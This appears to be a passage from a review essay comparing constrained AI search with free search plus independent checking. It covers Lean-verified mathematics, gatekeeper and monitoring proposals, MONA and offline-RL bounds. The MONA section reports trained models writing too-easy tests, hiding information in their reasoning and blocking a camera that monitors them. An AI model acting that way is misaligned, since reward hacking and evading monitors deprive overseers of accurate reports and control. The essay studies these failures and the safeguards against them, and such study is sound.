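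Aguirre thinks people can get almost everything they want from AI in this way and "may lose surprisingly little". He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, who need powerful tools more than digital replacements. He cites some narrow systems that already outperform people at particular tasks, including scientific prediction. He concedes that cures for all diseases will take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He doesn't estimate what AGI would add, so his claim that people may lose little rests on his judgement.

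His demanding standard for control requires people to make the important decisions, and any autonomous part to come with a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. He hopes mathematical proofs about programs can eventually provide such numbers for AI, though people can now prove only simple properties of quite short programs. Asked whether society can manage even Tool AI, he answers "a clear…maybe", and he limits that hope to systems about as powerful as the best ones when he wrote.

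### Lives lost to delay

People die while they wait for cures. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the toll of disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 deaths a day and argues that superintelligence could prevent a large part of it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence arrived safely, they could keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

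(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33%.

In further models, where the risk falls while researchers work on safety, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. For many settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to the point where AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

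The daily toll amounts to 62 million deaths a year, or about 0.8% of a world population of 8 billion. A constraint that delayed the prevention of all these deaths by ten years would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about 8 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay lost. The required reduction is larger in Bostrom's models, because they give everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That is about three times the current rate, so the models probably overstate the harm of a short delay.

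Advocates of bounded AI can reply that their systems would also find cures. Bostrom agrees that this would matter. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He doubts that medicine will improve so quickly without superintelligence, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach people worldwide. But in his models, death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds, and a superintelligence's medicines would presumably need trials too.

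The calculation also covers only people alive today. Bostrom had planned to analyse the risk to humanity's whole future as well, but left that out for length, according to a note at the head of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's online discussion, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that Bostrom wouldn't endorse this narrow standpoint all things considered, though it may be one part of a better view. Anyone who also counts future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct, should accept a much longer delay.

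Aguirre replies that waiting keeps the benefits available, so almost everyone will still enjoy them later. This is reasonable for a delay of a year or two, but over ten years about 600 million people would die at the current rate. The number of those deaths that a support constraint would cause depends on how many effective cures it would block, which excludes drugs that look good only because the model is wrong.

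### Competitors without a constraint

A developer who accepts a constraint may lose ground to one who doesn't. In some fields, the careless competitor bears the loss. A drug company that lets its optimizer search far from the data has to pay for the candidates that fail, just as the grower loses yield when she trusts her curve at a dose of 5.1. Cohen and colleagues note that researchers have also used KL penalties simply to make training stable and efficient. Competition is a stronger objection where a developer keeps the gains and everyone shares the harm. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

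Aguirre answers that building superintelligence first would not give a country lasting power. He says a race between the United States and China would decide only "which nation superintelligence gets first". Keep the Future Human announces a later essay of his with the same claim in its subtitle, that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". He wants the US government to fund an Apollo-scale programme for controllable AI, with security built into chips and with software that engineers can prove secure. If he is right, a country that holds back loses no lasting advantage to its rival, though it may still suffer if the rival's system causes a disaster. But if the rival can control its system, his argument fails and the cautious country has fallen behind.

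An agreement not to build superintelligence would remove the dilemma, and *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarizes Ord's view that the United States and China could eventually reach one. Ord thinks sceptics expect the dangers to remain abstract, whereas gradual progress would let governments see them in existing systems. But if AI began to improve itself and progress suddenly accelerated, the first laboratory to reach that point could effectively be many years ahead, which would make racing more attractive. Bostrom warns that a pause could push work towards less scrupulous developers, into secret programmes or into the military.

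Governments would also have to check that everyone was complying. Aguirre's chip security would help them control how much computing power a developer uses, but not check whether a program's search stays close to its data. A support constraint would therefore be harder to enforce by treaty than a cap on computing power.

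## The case for free search and strict checking before use

All the rules so far limit the system's own choices. Another approach leaves the search free and limits only what people act on. A system may propose any drug, proof or plan, however strange, but nobody uses a proposal until it has passed an independent check. If the check is good enough, people can keep the inventions and throw out the exploits, which partly removes the need to choose between novelty and safety. The approach works best in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

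### Proposal, check and use

The system searches for a candidate solution somewhere it can't affect anything else. A checker that doesn't rely on the system's own estimates then examines the candidate, and people use it if it passes and discard it if it fails. An unusual candidate can therefore be used if it passes, even though a support constraint would have rejected it for being unusual.

The check has to be very strict when good candidates are rare. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is good and the check passes every good one. If it also passes 1% of the bad ones, then out of a million proposals it passes 1,000 good and 9,990 bad, so 91% of what people use is bad. To cut that share to 0.1%, the check must pass no more than about one bad proposal in a million.

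Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong answer will pass. If each wrong answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, independently of the others, a system that submits 10,000 wrong answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. A system that learns from the checker's verdicts may need far fewer attempts. Free search therefore needs a checker with almost no errors for the system to find.

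### Erdős problems and a proof checker

Mathematics has such a checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so a mathematician doesn't have to trust the system that wrote it.

The research organization Epoch AI uses Lean to test AI systems on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for difficulty and interest. The AI works in a container without network access and submits a proof or disproof to a program called Comparator, which has its own trusted copy of the problem statement. Comparator accepts the submission only if it proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes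 Lean's kernel. People must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation of the container. They must also trust that the Lean statement expresses the original problem, so Bloom reviewed Epoch AI's machine-generated statements.

In the first round, five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved a total of five. It disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time, but proved another in only one of three attempts. The computing cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution, and 172 attempts on the other problems produced no solutions. Those failures wasted money but didn't lead anyone to rely on a false theorem.

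By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved. Epoch AI counts solutions by both humans and machines, and attributes many of them to a single release by OpenAI that month. The tested models could not have learned the answers in training, because their training data ended before anyone had solved any of the problems.

Strict checking can also require much more work. An OpenAI model had earlier found an 18-page disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The written proof could cite a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library, but the formal version had to derive it from first principles. A system that finds a correct proof but lacks the resources to formalize it fails the test. Lean is thus easiest to use where its library is already well developed. People can extend the library with little risk of error because the kernel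 checks each addition, whereas no similar method exists for extending a drug designer's data. Although Lean surely contains some bugs, Epoch AI expects false proofs to get through only very rarely.

### 722 manuscripts, fewer than half with formal proofs

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra. Humans prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. On 6 October, OpenAI published far more results than it had formalized. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

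About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure at the end of November. Human readers have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two had borrowed (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Fourteen more needed revisions, some to repair proofs.

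Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, because nobody can work out how often it succeeds without them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read 30 manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

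Human checking is slow partly because many of the manuscripts are hard to read, and even a correct result is of limited use to people who can't follow it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem), and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, exists as rigorous mathematics. OpenAI released its model's output for the first two. It has withheld the third, a 1,147-page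 proof, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This follows the order of proposal, check and use, but outsiders can't yet judge how good the check is.

### A verified theorem with an unverified explanation

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that an accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the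 translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it proves less, and its proof uses a different calculation. Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem but differs from the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

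This matters little to someone who needs only the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma may find that the checked lemma is not the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, proposes showing readers which steps of a formal proof correspond to which steps of a detailed written one, and leaving them to make the final judgement on whether the translation is faithful.

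### How new the ideas are

Mathematicians who studied the earlier results closely found that the conclusions were new but rested mostly on known ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said of the unit-distance result that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools behind this result were familiar but their use on this problem appeared to be new. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto attributed the AI's advantage partly to its ability to persist with difficult approaches longer than mathematicians can.

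Two of the ten August results fit the same description. One settled an old question by showing that some groups, a basic kind of algebraic object, can't be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Another improved the best limit on how densely balls can fit together in very high-dimensional spaces, using an argument from a 2016 paper. Stephen Miller, who co-wrote that paper, complained in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that OpenAI had effectively plagiarized it. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result about groups both creative and elementary.

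Opinion on the October manuscripts is less settled. One reports progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would win an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes his comment, which came within a day or so of the release, too soon for a full review. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or ran against expert opinion, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

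These cases support free search because a rule that kept a system close to what experts believe might have prevented it from looking for some of these disproofs, while a proof checker accepts disproofs as well as proofs. The cases are weaker evidence that free search produces radical novelty, since the best-studied results combine methods already in the literature. A system could have stayed close to human methods and still reached a conclusion that humans thought false. Whether training takes language models beyond their base models at all is a separate question.

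### A gatekeeper for actions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, extends the separation of ideas from actions beyond mathematics. It proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would form theories to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities attached, but would pursue no goals in the world. To keep it that way, its builders would fix a training objective that doesn't depend on real-world interactions, or restrict the system to questions about hypothetical cases. Researchers could use its ideas, including in work on smarter AI. The system could also serve as a guardrail for another AI, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

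David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stricter gatekeeper in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The gatekeeper has three parts: a mathematical world model of how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. The AI may be as inventive as its builders like, provided it supplies the proof. Developers would have to show that any system above some threshold of risk or capability is safe before using it.

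Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out in 2024 to show that such gatekeepers could work in practice. It has since narrowed its aims. In November 2025 it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because ordinary commercial models were improving so fast, and moved the phase's £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then its director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would more likely than not have chosen no team for that phase. Ammann writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first, and is due to end in late 2027.

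Cybersecurity suits the method because software follows exact rules, as a game of Go does. An earlier US defence programme built software with proofs of correctness, and attackers tried for a long time to break it but failed, even when it ran on a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple adds that a proof kernel is harder for an AI to cheat than an ordinary set of tests, because a proof must cover every case.

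Outside software, the guarantees are more limited. Ammann writes that a planning tool's guarantees would be relative to a formal model, and that as proofs grow, people have to put more of their trust in specifications and assumptions. For fields such as epidemiology and ecology, where causes are uncertain, she says the programme may need to check that a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model can still be false. The programme also plans monitors that compare incoming observations with the model and raise an alarm when they disagree. Some designs include a simpler backup controller. These safeguards help if the first sign of trouble comes early enough for the backup to prevent serious harm.

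### Approving one step at a time

A human overseer can act as the check where nobody can write a formal specification. Farquhar and colleagues use this idea in a training method that they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards the action at step t only with

rᴵ(t) + rᴬ(t),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The AI can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer can recognize as useful when the action is taken.

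MONA is meant to prevent exploits that take several steps. The experiments covered three settings. In the first, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training rewards the first step for success in the second, so the model can learn to write tests that are too easy. With MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on the overseer's judgment of them, so the model gets no extra reward for writing tests that are easy to pass later. The second setting involves loan decisions in which the model may hide information in its own reasoning. In the third, a simulated agent moves boxes on a grid and can block the camera that watches it. MONA prevented multi-step exploits that ordinary training produced, without anyone having to detect them.

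MONA also gives up some good strategies. Suppose a conventional first step has an approval of 0.6 and leads to a result worth 0.6, while a strange first step has an approval of 0.2 and leads to a result worth 1. Ordinary training can try both and learn the strange one. If the immediate rewards are equal, MONA learns the conventional one, unless the overseer comes to understand why the strange step works and approves it. MONA would also reject the strange step if it were an exploit that scored 1 but had no true worth, because its approval would still be low. An overseer who judged by ordinary human play would probably have given AlphaGo's move 37 little approval.

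*MONA* (2025) describes the method as a trade in which an AI may still exploit errors in the reward for a single step, but such exploits are easier to deal with than multi-step ones. The overseer's foresight, rather than the data, therefore limits the AI's plans. An expert can approve steps that nobody has taken, so this limit may leave more room for novelty than a support constraint. But the expert is also making a prediction, which may be wrong in an unfamiliar case.

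### A valid proof and a failed crop

No proof kernel can check what a plan will do to the world, because that requires predicting the plan's effects with a world model that is right about the new case. For example, suppose the grower's program proposes a fertilizer dose of 5.1 and attaches a formal proof that the extra yield will be at least 12. The proof starts from her fitted curve, 5.1x − 0.5x², and every step is valid, so Lean would accept it. But the curve is wrong at that dose, where the real extra yield is 4.6.

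She can make the check stricter by also using the second curve that her noisy readings allow, 6.9x − 1.5x², and accepting a dose only if both curves predict at least 7. The check then rejects a dose of 5.1, where the second curve predicts a loss of 3.8. The highest dose that passes is just under 3.1, and among the passing doses it is also where the first curve predicts the highest yield. If the program proposes that dose, the real yield is 9.0, which is higher than the yield at either the hard boundary of 2 or the fully pessimistic choice of 2.3. The result depends on the standard she sets, because if she required 8, the check would reject every dose, including those she has already tried.

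Now suppose the soil contains something that kills the crop at any dose above 2.5. Neither curve includes this, and readings at 0, 1 and 2 can't reveal it, so the check passes 3.1 and the crop dies. She could add a model in which the crop dies above 2.5, and the check would then reject 3.1. But her readings fit equally well with a crop that dies above 2.1, or above 2.01. A check that includes all such models rejects every dose above 2, which brings back the hard boundary and loses the extra yield.

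If a soil chemist can use knowledge from outside the readings to rule out a sudden collapse, the check can safely pass more doses. Otherwise the grower has to find out by trying, perhaps by raising the dose a little each round. If she starts with a single bed, she can limit her loss to that bed's crop without predicting what the fertilizer will do there, as long as she is confident that the damage can't spread the way the fallout from the Castle Bravo test did.

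## How much performance the constraint costs

### Two baselines

Stopping at a dose of 2 gives the grower an extra yield of 8. Whether she loses or gains by stopping there depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she had known the true curve, she would have used a dose of 3 and gained 9, so the boundary reduces her yield by 1. If she had trusted her fitted curve without a boundary, she would have used a dose of 5.1 and gained 4.6, so the boundary raises her yield by 3.4.

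Developers rarely have a perfect model of the world, so their practical alternative to a constrained search is to let the same flawed model search freely. The constrained search often performs better. Critics who point to missed cures are comparing the constrained system with one that has a perfect model, which it can at best match.

Let f again be the true value, b the best option anywhere and b′ the best option inside the region. The constrained system picks c′, and free search with the same model picks c. The constrained system's loss is

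f(b) − f(c′) = [f(b) − f(b′)] + [f(b′) − f(c′)].

The first bracket is the value outside the region, and the second is the loss from model errors inside it. Free search loses f(b) − f(c). The grower loses 1 + 0 with constrained search and 4.4 with free search.

As a model improves, the option it would choose without the constraint performs closer to the best option available, and eventually matches it. The gap between the best option overall and the best one inside the validated region stays the same until somebody widens the region. So a boundary that improves results with a poor model will eventually worsen them as the model improves, unless the best option is already inside the region.

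### Go, where the model was already exact

Go shows the performance lost to the constraint almost in isolation, because a program's model of the rules is exact. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score exaggerates the effect of training on human games, since the two programs also differed in design. For a closer comparison, DeepMind trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

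Pure imitation is about as tight as a constraint can be. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob et al., 2022) tests a looser one, using chess and Go programs that search ahead with a KL penalty for departing from a network that imitates people. The programs played better than the network alone and also predicted human moves more accurately, perhaps because strong human players look ahead too. Some of the benefit of search is therefore available close to human play, but the rest, including most of what made AlphaGo Zero superhuman, presumably requires moving further from it.

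### How soon the best policy leaves the region

When a system has to learn its model from old data, the loss depends on which situations and actions the best policy leads to. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) derived a bound on this loss for a pessimistic planner in *MOReL*. The planner learns a model of what follows each action and marks a situation-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the model is accurate there. It then changes the model so that every unknown pair leads to a dead end with the worst possible reward forever, and looks for the best policy in the altered model.

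A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. Let R be the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring, and let T be the step at which the truly best policy first tries something unknown. If the planner finds the best policy in its altered model and knows how episodes start, then

loss ≤ (2R/(1 − γ)) · E[γᵀ] + (4γR/(1 − γ)²) · α.

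Here E is an average over runs, and α is the largest error the planner allows in the known region, measured as the biggest difference between the true and predicted probability of any event. If the best policy never leaves the known region, T is infinite and the first term is zero.

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total discounted reward can range from −100 to 100, so 2R/(1 − γ) is 200, the width of that range. If the best policy leaves the region at step 100, γᵀ is 0.37 and the first term of the bound is 73. If it leaves at step 500, γᵀ is under 0.01 and the term is 1.3. If it leaves at step 100 in only one run out of ten, the term is 7.3. If its first step is already outside the region, γᵀ is 1 and the term is 200, so the bound guarantees nothing.

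The loss at step 500 is small because the discounting gives little weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.999, leaving at step 500 gives a factor of 0.61. People who value a cure in ten years almost as much as one today should use a discount factor close to 1, and for them even a late departure from the region can mean a large loss.

The second term is also hard to keep small. At γ = 0.99 it is 39,600 times α, so keeping it below 1% of the range requires a model whose probabilities are off by at most about one in 20,000. A planner can lower α, but then fewer pairs count as known and the best policy leaves the region sooner.

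Kidambi and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every offline method, constrained or not. For γ of at least 0.95, there is an environment where the best policy spends at most a share ε of its discounted time on pairs missing from the data, and any policy learned from those data alone loses at least

(R/(4(1 − γ)²)) · ε/ln(1/(1 − γ)).

The result holds for ε up to (1 − γ)/ln(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 0.2% at γ = 0.99. At that ε, the unavoidable loss is 1.2 out of 200, and the upper bound on the pessimistic planner's loss, with unlimited data, is 43. The two bounds differ by a factor of 8 · ln(1/(1 − γ)), about 37 here, so they match except for a constant and a logarithm. In such an environment the loss is due to the data, so dropping the constraint wouldn't recover it.

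### When pessimism is the best guarantee

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) separates two causes of loss. *Spurious correlation* is the loss from choosing an option because its estimate happens to be too high. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the loss that remains because the data contain too little information about the best option. Pessimism can remove the first loss but not the second.

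Suppose a clinic has tried one treatment 100 times and ten others once each. The familiar treatment has a true benefit of 1, the others have none, and each trial adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar treatment's average is accurate to about 0.1, but the highest of the ten single readings will usually be above 1. A clinic that picks the highest average therefore chooses a useless treatment about 82% of the time. If it first subtracts three standard errors from each average (0.3 for the familiar treatment and 3 for each of the others), it makes that mistake about one time in 1,000.

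Now suppose the clinic has only one alternative, tried once, and its true benefit is 2, so it is now the better treatment. Under the same procedure as before, choosing the highest average finds it 84% of the time, while the pessimistic rule finds it less than 5% of the time.

Jin and colleagues prove that if the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. In the clinic, this bound is 0.6 when the familiar treatment is best and 6 when the barely tested one is. The bound doesn't depend on how poorly the data cover the bad options, or on how far the learned policy departs from the one used to gather the data. If the data cover the best policy's path well, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes, so four times as much data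 halves it.

For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features, they also prove that pessimism is minimax optimal, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of an episode. No other method can therefore have a much better worst-case guarantee, but pessimism isn't necessarily the best rule on average. A clinic with good reason to think that new treatments often work would do better with a smaller penalty, though its guarantee would be weaker.

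### Simulated robots

Kidambi and colleagues tested a practical version of their planner on simulated robots that learn to hop, walk or run. It trains four models and treats a state-action pair as unknown when their predictions differ by more than a threshold. They also ran the same kind of planning on a learned model without this safeguard, which comes close to isolating the constraint's effect. At first the version without the safeguard did about as well as some earlier offline methods. But after a few hundred rounds of improvement, its performance on three of the four robots could fall quickly, while the version with the safeguard improved steadily.

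D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, is scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert one gets 100. MOReL, a constrained method, averaged 64 over 12 tasks. SAC, an ordinary learning algorithm with no safeguard against gaps in the data, averaged 4. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap. MOReL beat the expert on one task, scoring 109. SAC beat MOReL on only one task, by 31 to 26, using data that a random policy had gathered for a running robot.

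The data mattered a great deal. Kidambi and colleagues gave MOReL equally large datasets from a random policy and from a partly trained one:

| Robot | Partly trained policy itself | MOReL on that policy's data | MOReL on random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | about 1,000 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| HalfCheetah | about 4,000 | 6,028 | 2,698 |
| Walker2d | about 1,000 | 3,709 | 1,290 |
| Ant | about 1,000 | 3,663 | 1,001 |

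MOReL stayed in the known region and still scored 1.5 to 3.7 times as high as the policy that had explored that region. With random data, the same method scored 35% to 73% lower than with that policy's data. Better data may therefore do more than a cleverer constraint to reduce the performance a developer gives up.

### Designs from a fixed dataset

In offline design, a program sees a fixed list of designs with their scores and must propose better ones without testing any. Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models for this in 2021. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes these models as learning deliberately low estimates for designs unlike those in the data. In 2022 the same group published Design-Bench, which became a popular test. Its tasks include choosing the 60 numbers that set the shape of a four-legged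 robot and choosing 8 or 10 letters of DNA that a protein will bind to, according to *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026), which uses the 2021 method as one of 12 baselines.

Researchers have since proposed many other methods. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. Their own method had the best average rank, 3.1. It arranges recorded designs into sequences that improve step by step, trains a generator to produce such sequences, and picks a varied set of candidates from the generator's output.

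A rank among methods doesn't show whether the winner beat the best design in the dataset or how far it fell short of the best possible one. A laboratory can find the true maximum for DNA sequences of eight letters by measuring all 65,536 of them, but nobody can test every design when each is described by 60 continuous numbers. All of these tasks also have fixed parts and a fixed measure of success, so a good score is evidence about improvements but only weak evidence about radical novelty.

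Theory gives a reason to expect large losses on some problems, whatever the method. Qian and colleagues review proofs that a program can learn some functions accurately from examples, and optimize them well if it can query them freely, but can't optimize them from the examples alone. One such problem is placing a fixed number of clinics to reach the most people. A planner who can look up how many people any set of sites would reach can get at least 63% of the best plan's reach by repeatedly adding the site that reaches the most additional people. With only a reasonable number of randomly drawn plans and their results, a method can learn to predict the reach of nearly every plan, but none can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best plan's reach, because the few plans it predicts badly can include the best ones.

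This is the weakness of validating a region on average, and it affects free search as much as constrained search. But Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several kinds of problem, the model needs to be accurate only at the points the optimizer visits on its way to a solution. Tests along that route could then do more good than the same number spread over the whole region, although the route itself depends on the model.

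### Bicycles near the data

Staying near the data can also help when nobody has written down every requirement. Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and Ahmed (2023), in *MCD*, built a program that modifies an existing bicycle to meet given targets. It searches for designs that change few features, stay close to the original and resemble the roughly 4,500 bicycles in a dataset. They compared it with a plain optimizer on a frame-design problem, then tested the results with checks that neither program had been given, for faults such as parts that intersect. The designs made near the data passed 35% of the time and averaged 0.92 violations, compared with 15% and 1.51 for the plain optimizer's designs.

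These figures are averages of three runs. They count usable designs but don't measure how well those designs perform, so they can't show whether the plain optimizer's fewer valid bicycles were lighter or stronger. They also don't separate the effect of staying near the dataset from the effect of staying near the original bicycle. Of the cautious designs, 65% still had at least one fault.

In another test under the constraint, Regenwetter and colleagues set six targets at once, covering weight, strength, air resistance, fit to the rider, and resemblance to a written description and a picture. No bicycle in the dataset met all six, but the program produced 100 designs that did, according to its predictive models. Nobody built the bicycles, so those predictions are untested.

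Staying close to the data didn't correct a badly chosen goal, though. When the team started with a 4.26 kg frame and asked only for one lighter than 3 kg, the program produced three that averaged 2.0 kg. Their average safety factor was 0.52, down from 1.24, and a value below 1 means the frame should fail under the test load. When the team also required a safety factor of at least 1.5, the program produced frames that averaged 2.3 kg with a safety factor of 1.8, but it switched from steel to aluminium or titanium. When the team ruled out a change of material as well, the program found steel frames that averaged 2.7 kg with a safety factor of 1.9.

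### Choosing among a language model's answers

Best-of-n sampling has the same two baselines when the scores come from a reward model, which is a learned estimate of quality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that how well any such method can do depends on how often the base policy gives good answers. They measure this with a coverage number C. If the aim is to make an answer of base probability p certain, C is 1/p. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on the base policy's answers. For every method there is then a case in which it loses at least

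¼ · √C · ε.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.02, this loss is 0.05 for a one-in-100 answer and 0.5 for a one-in-10,000 answer, which is as rare as move 37. The loss is larger for the rarer answer because an answer that appears once in 10,000 times adds almost nothing to the average error, so a reward model can be badly wrong about it and still look accurate.

Plain best-of-n improves at first as n grows and then gets worse, because more samples include more answers that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic alternative that reaches the lower bound up to a constant factor and keeps its guarantee however large n gets. It gives an answer y the probability

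β(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/k),

where β(y) is the base probability, r(y) the estimated reward, k a setting for caution, and λ a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. No answer can become more than roughly 1/k times as likely as before when rewards run from 0 to 1. This is a cap like the quantilizer's, so with k = 0.01 a one-in-a-million answer stays below about one in 10,000.

Block later co-wrote a criticism of this method. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) calls it "overly conservative in practice" because it holds back every unusual answer alike, including better ones. It rarely beats plain best-of-n when n is well chosen. Yu, Wu and Block instead subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. To set the penalty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. Where the network predicts badly, the answer is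 probably unusual and the penalty is large.

They tested this with a small Llama model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell in the table below gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512 answers.

| Test | Reward score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
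| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On every test, selecting answers with the penalty worked better than selecting by reward score alone, even when the latter used its best number of answers. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward score and picking the most typical answer worked best, as expected when the reward model is poor. On GSM8K, where the reward model is better, ignoring the score lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

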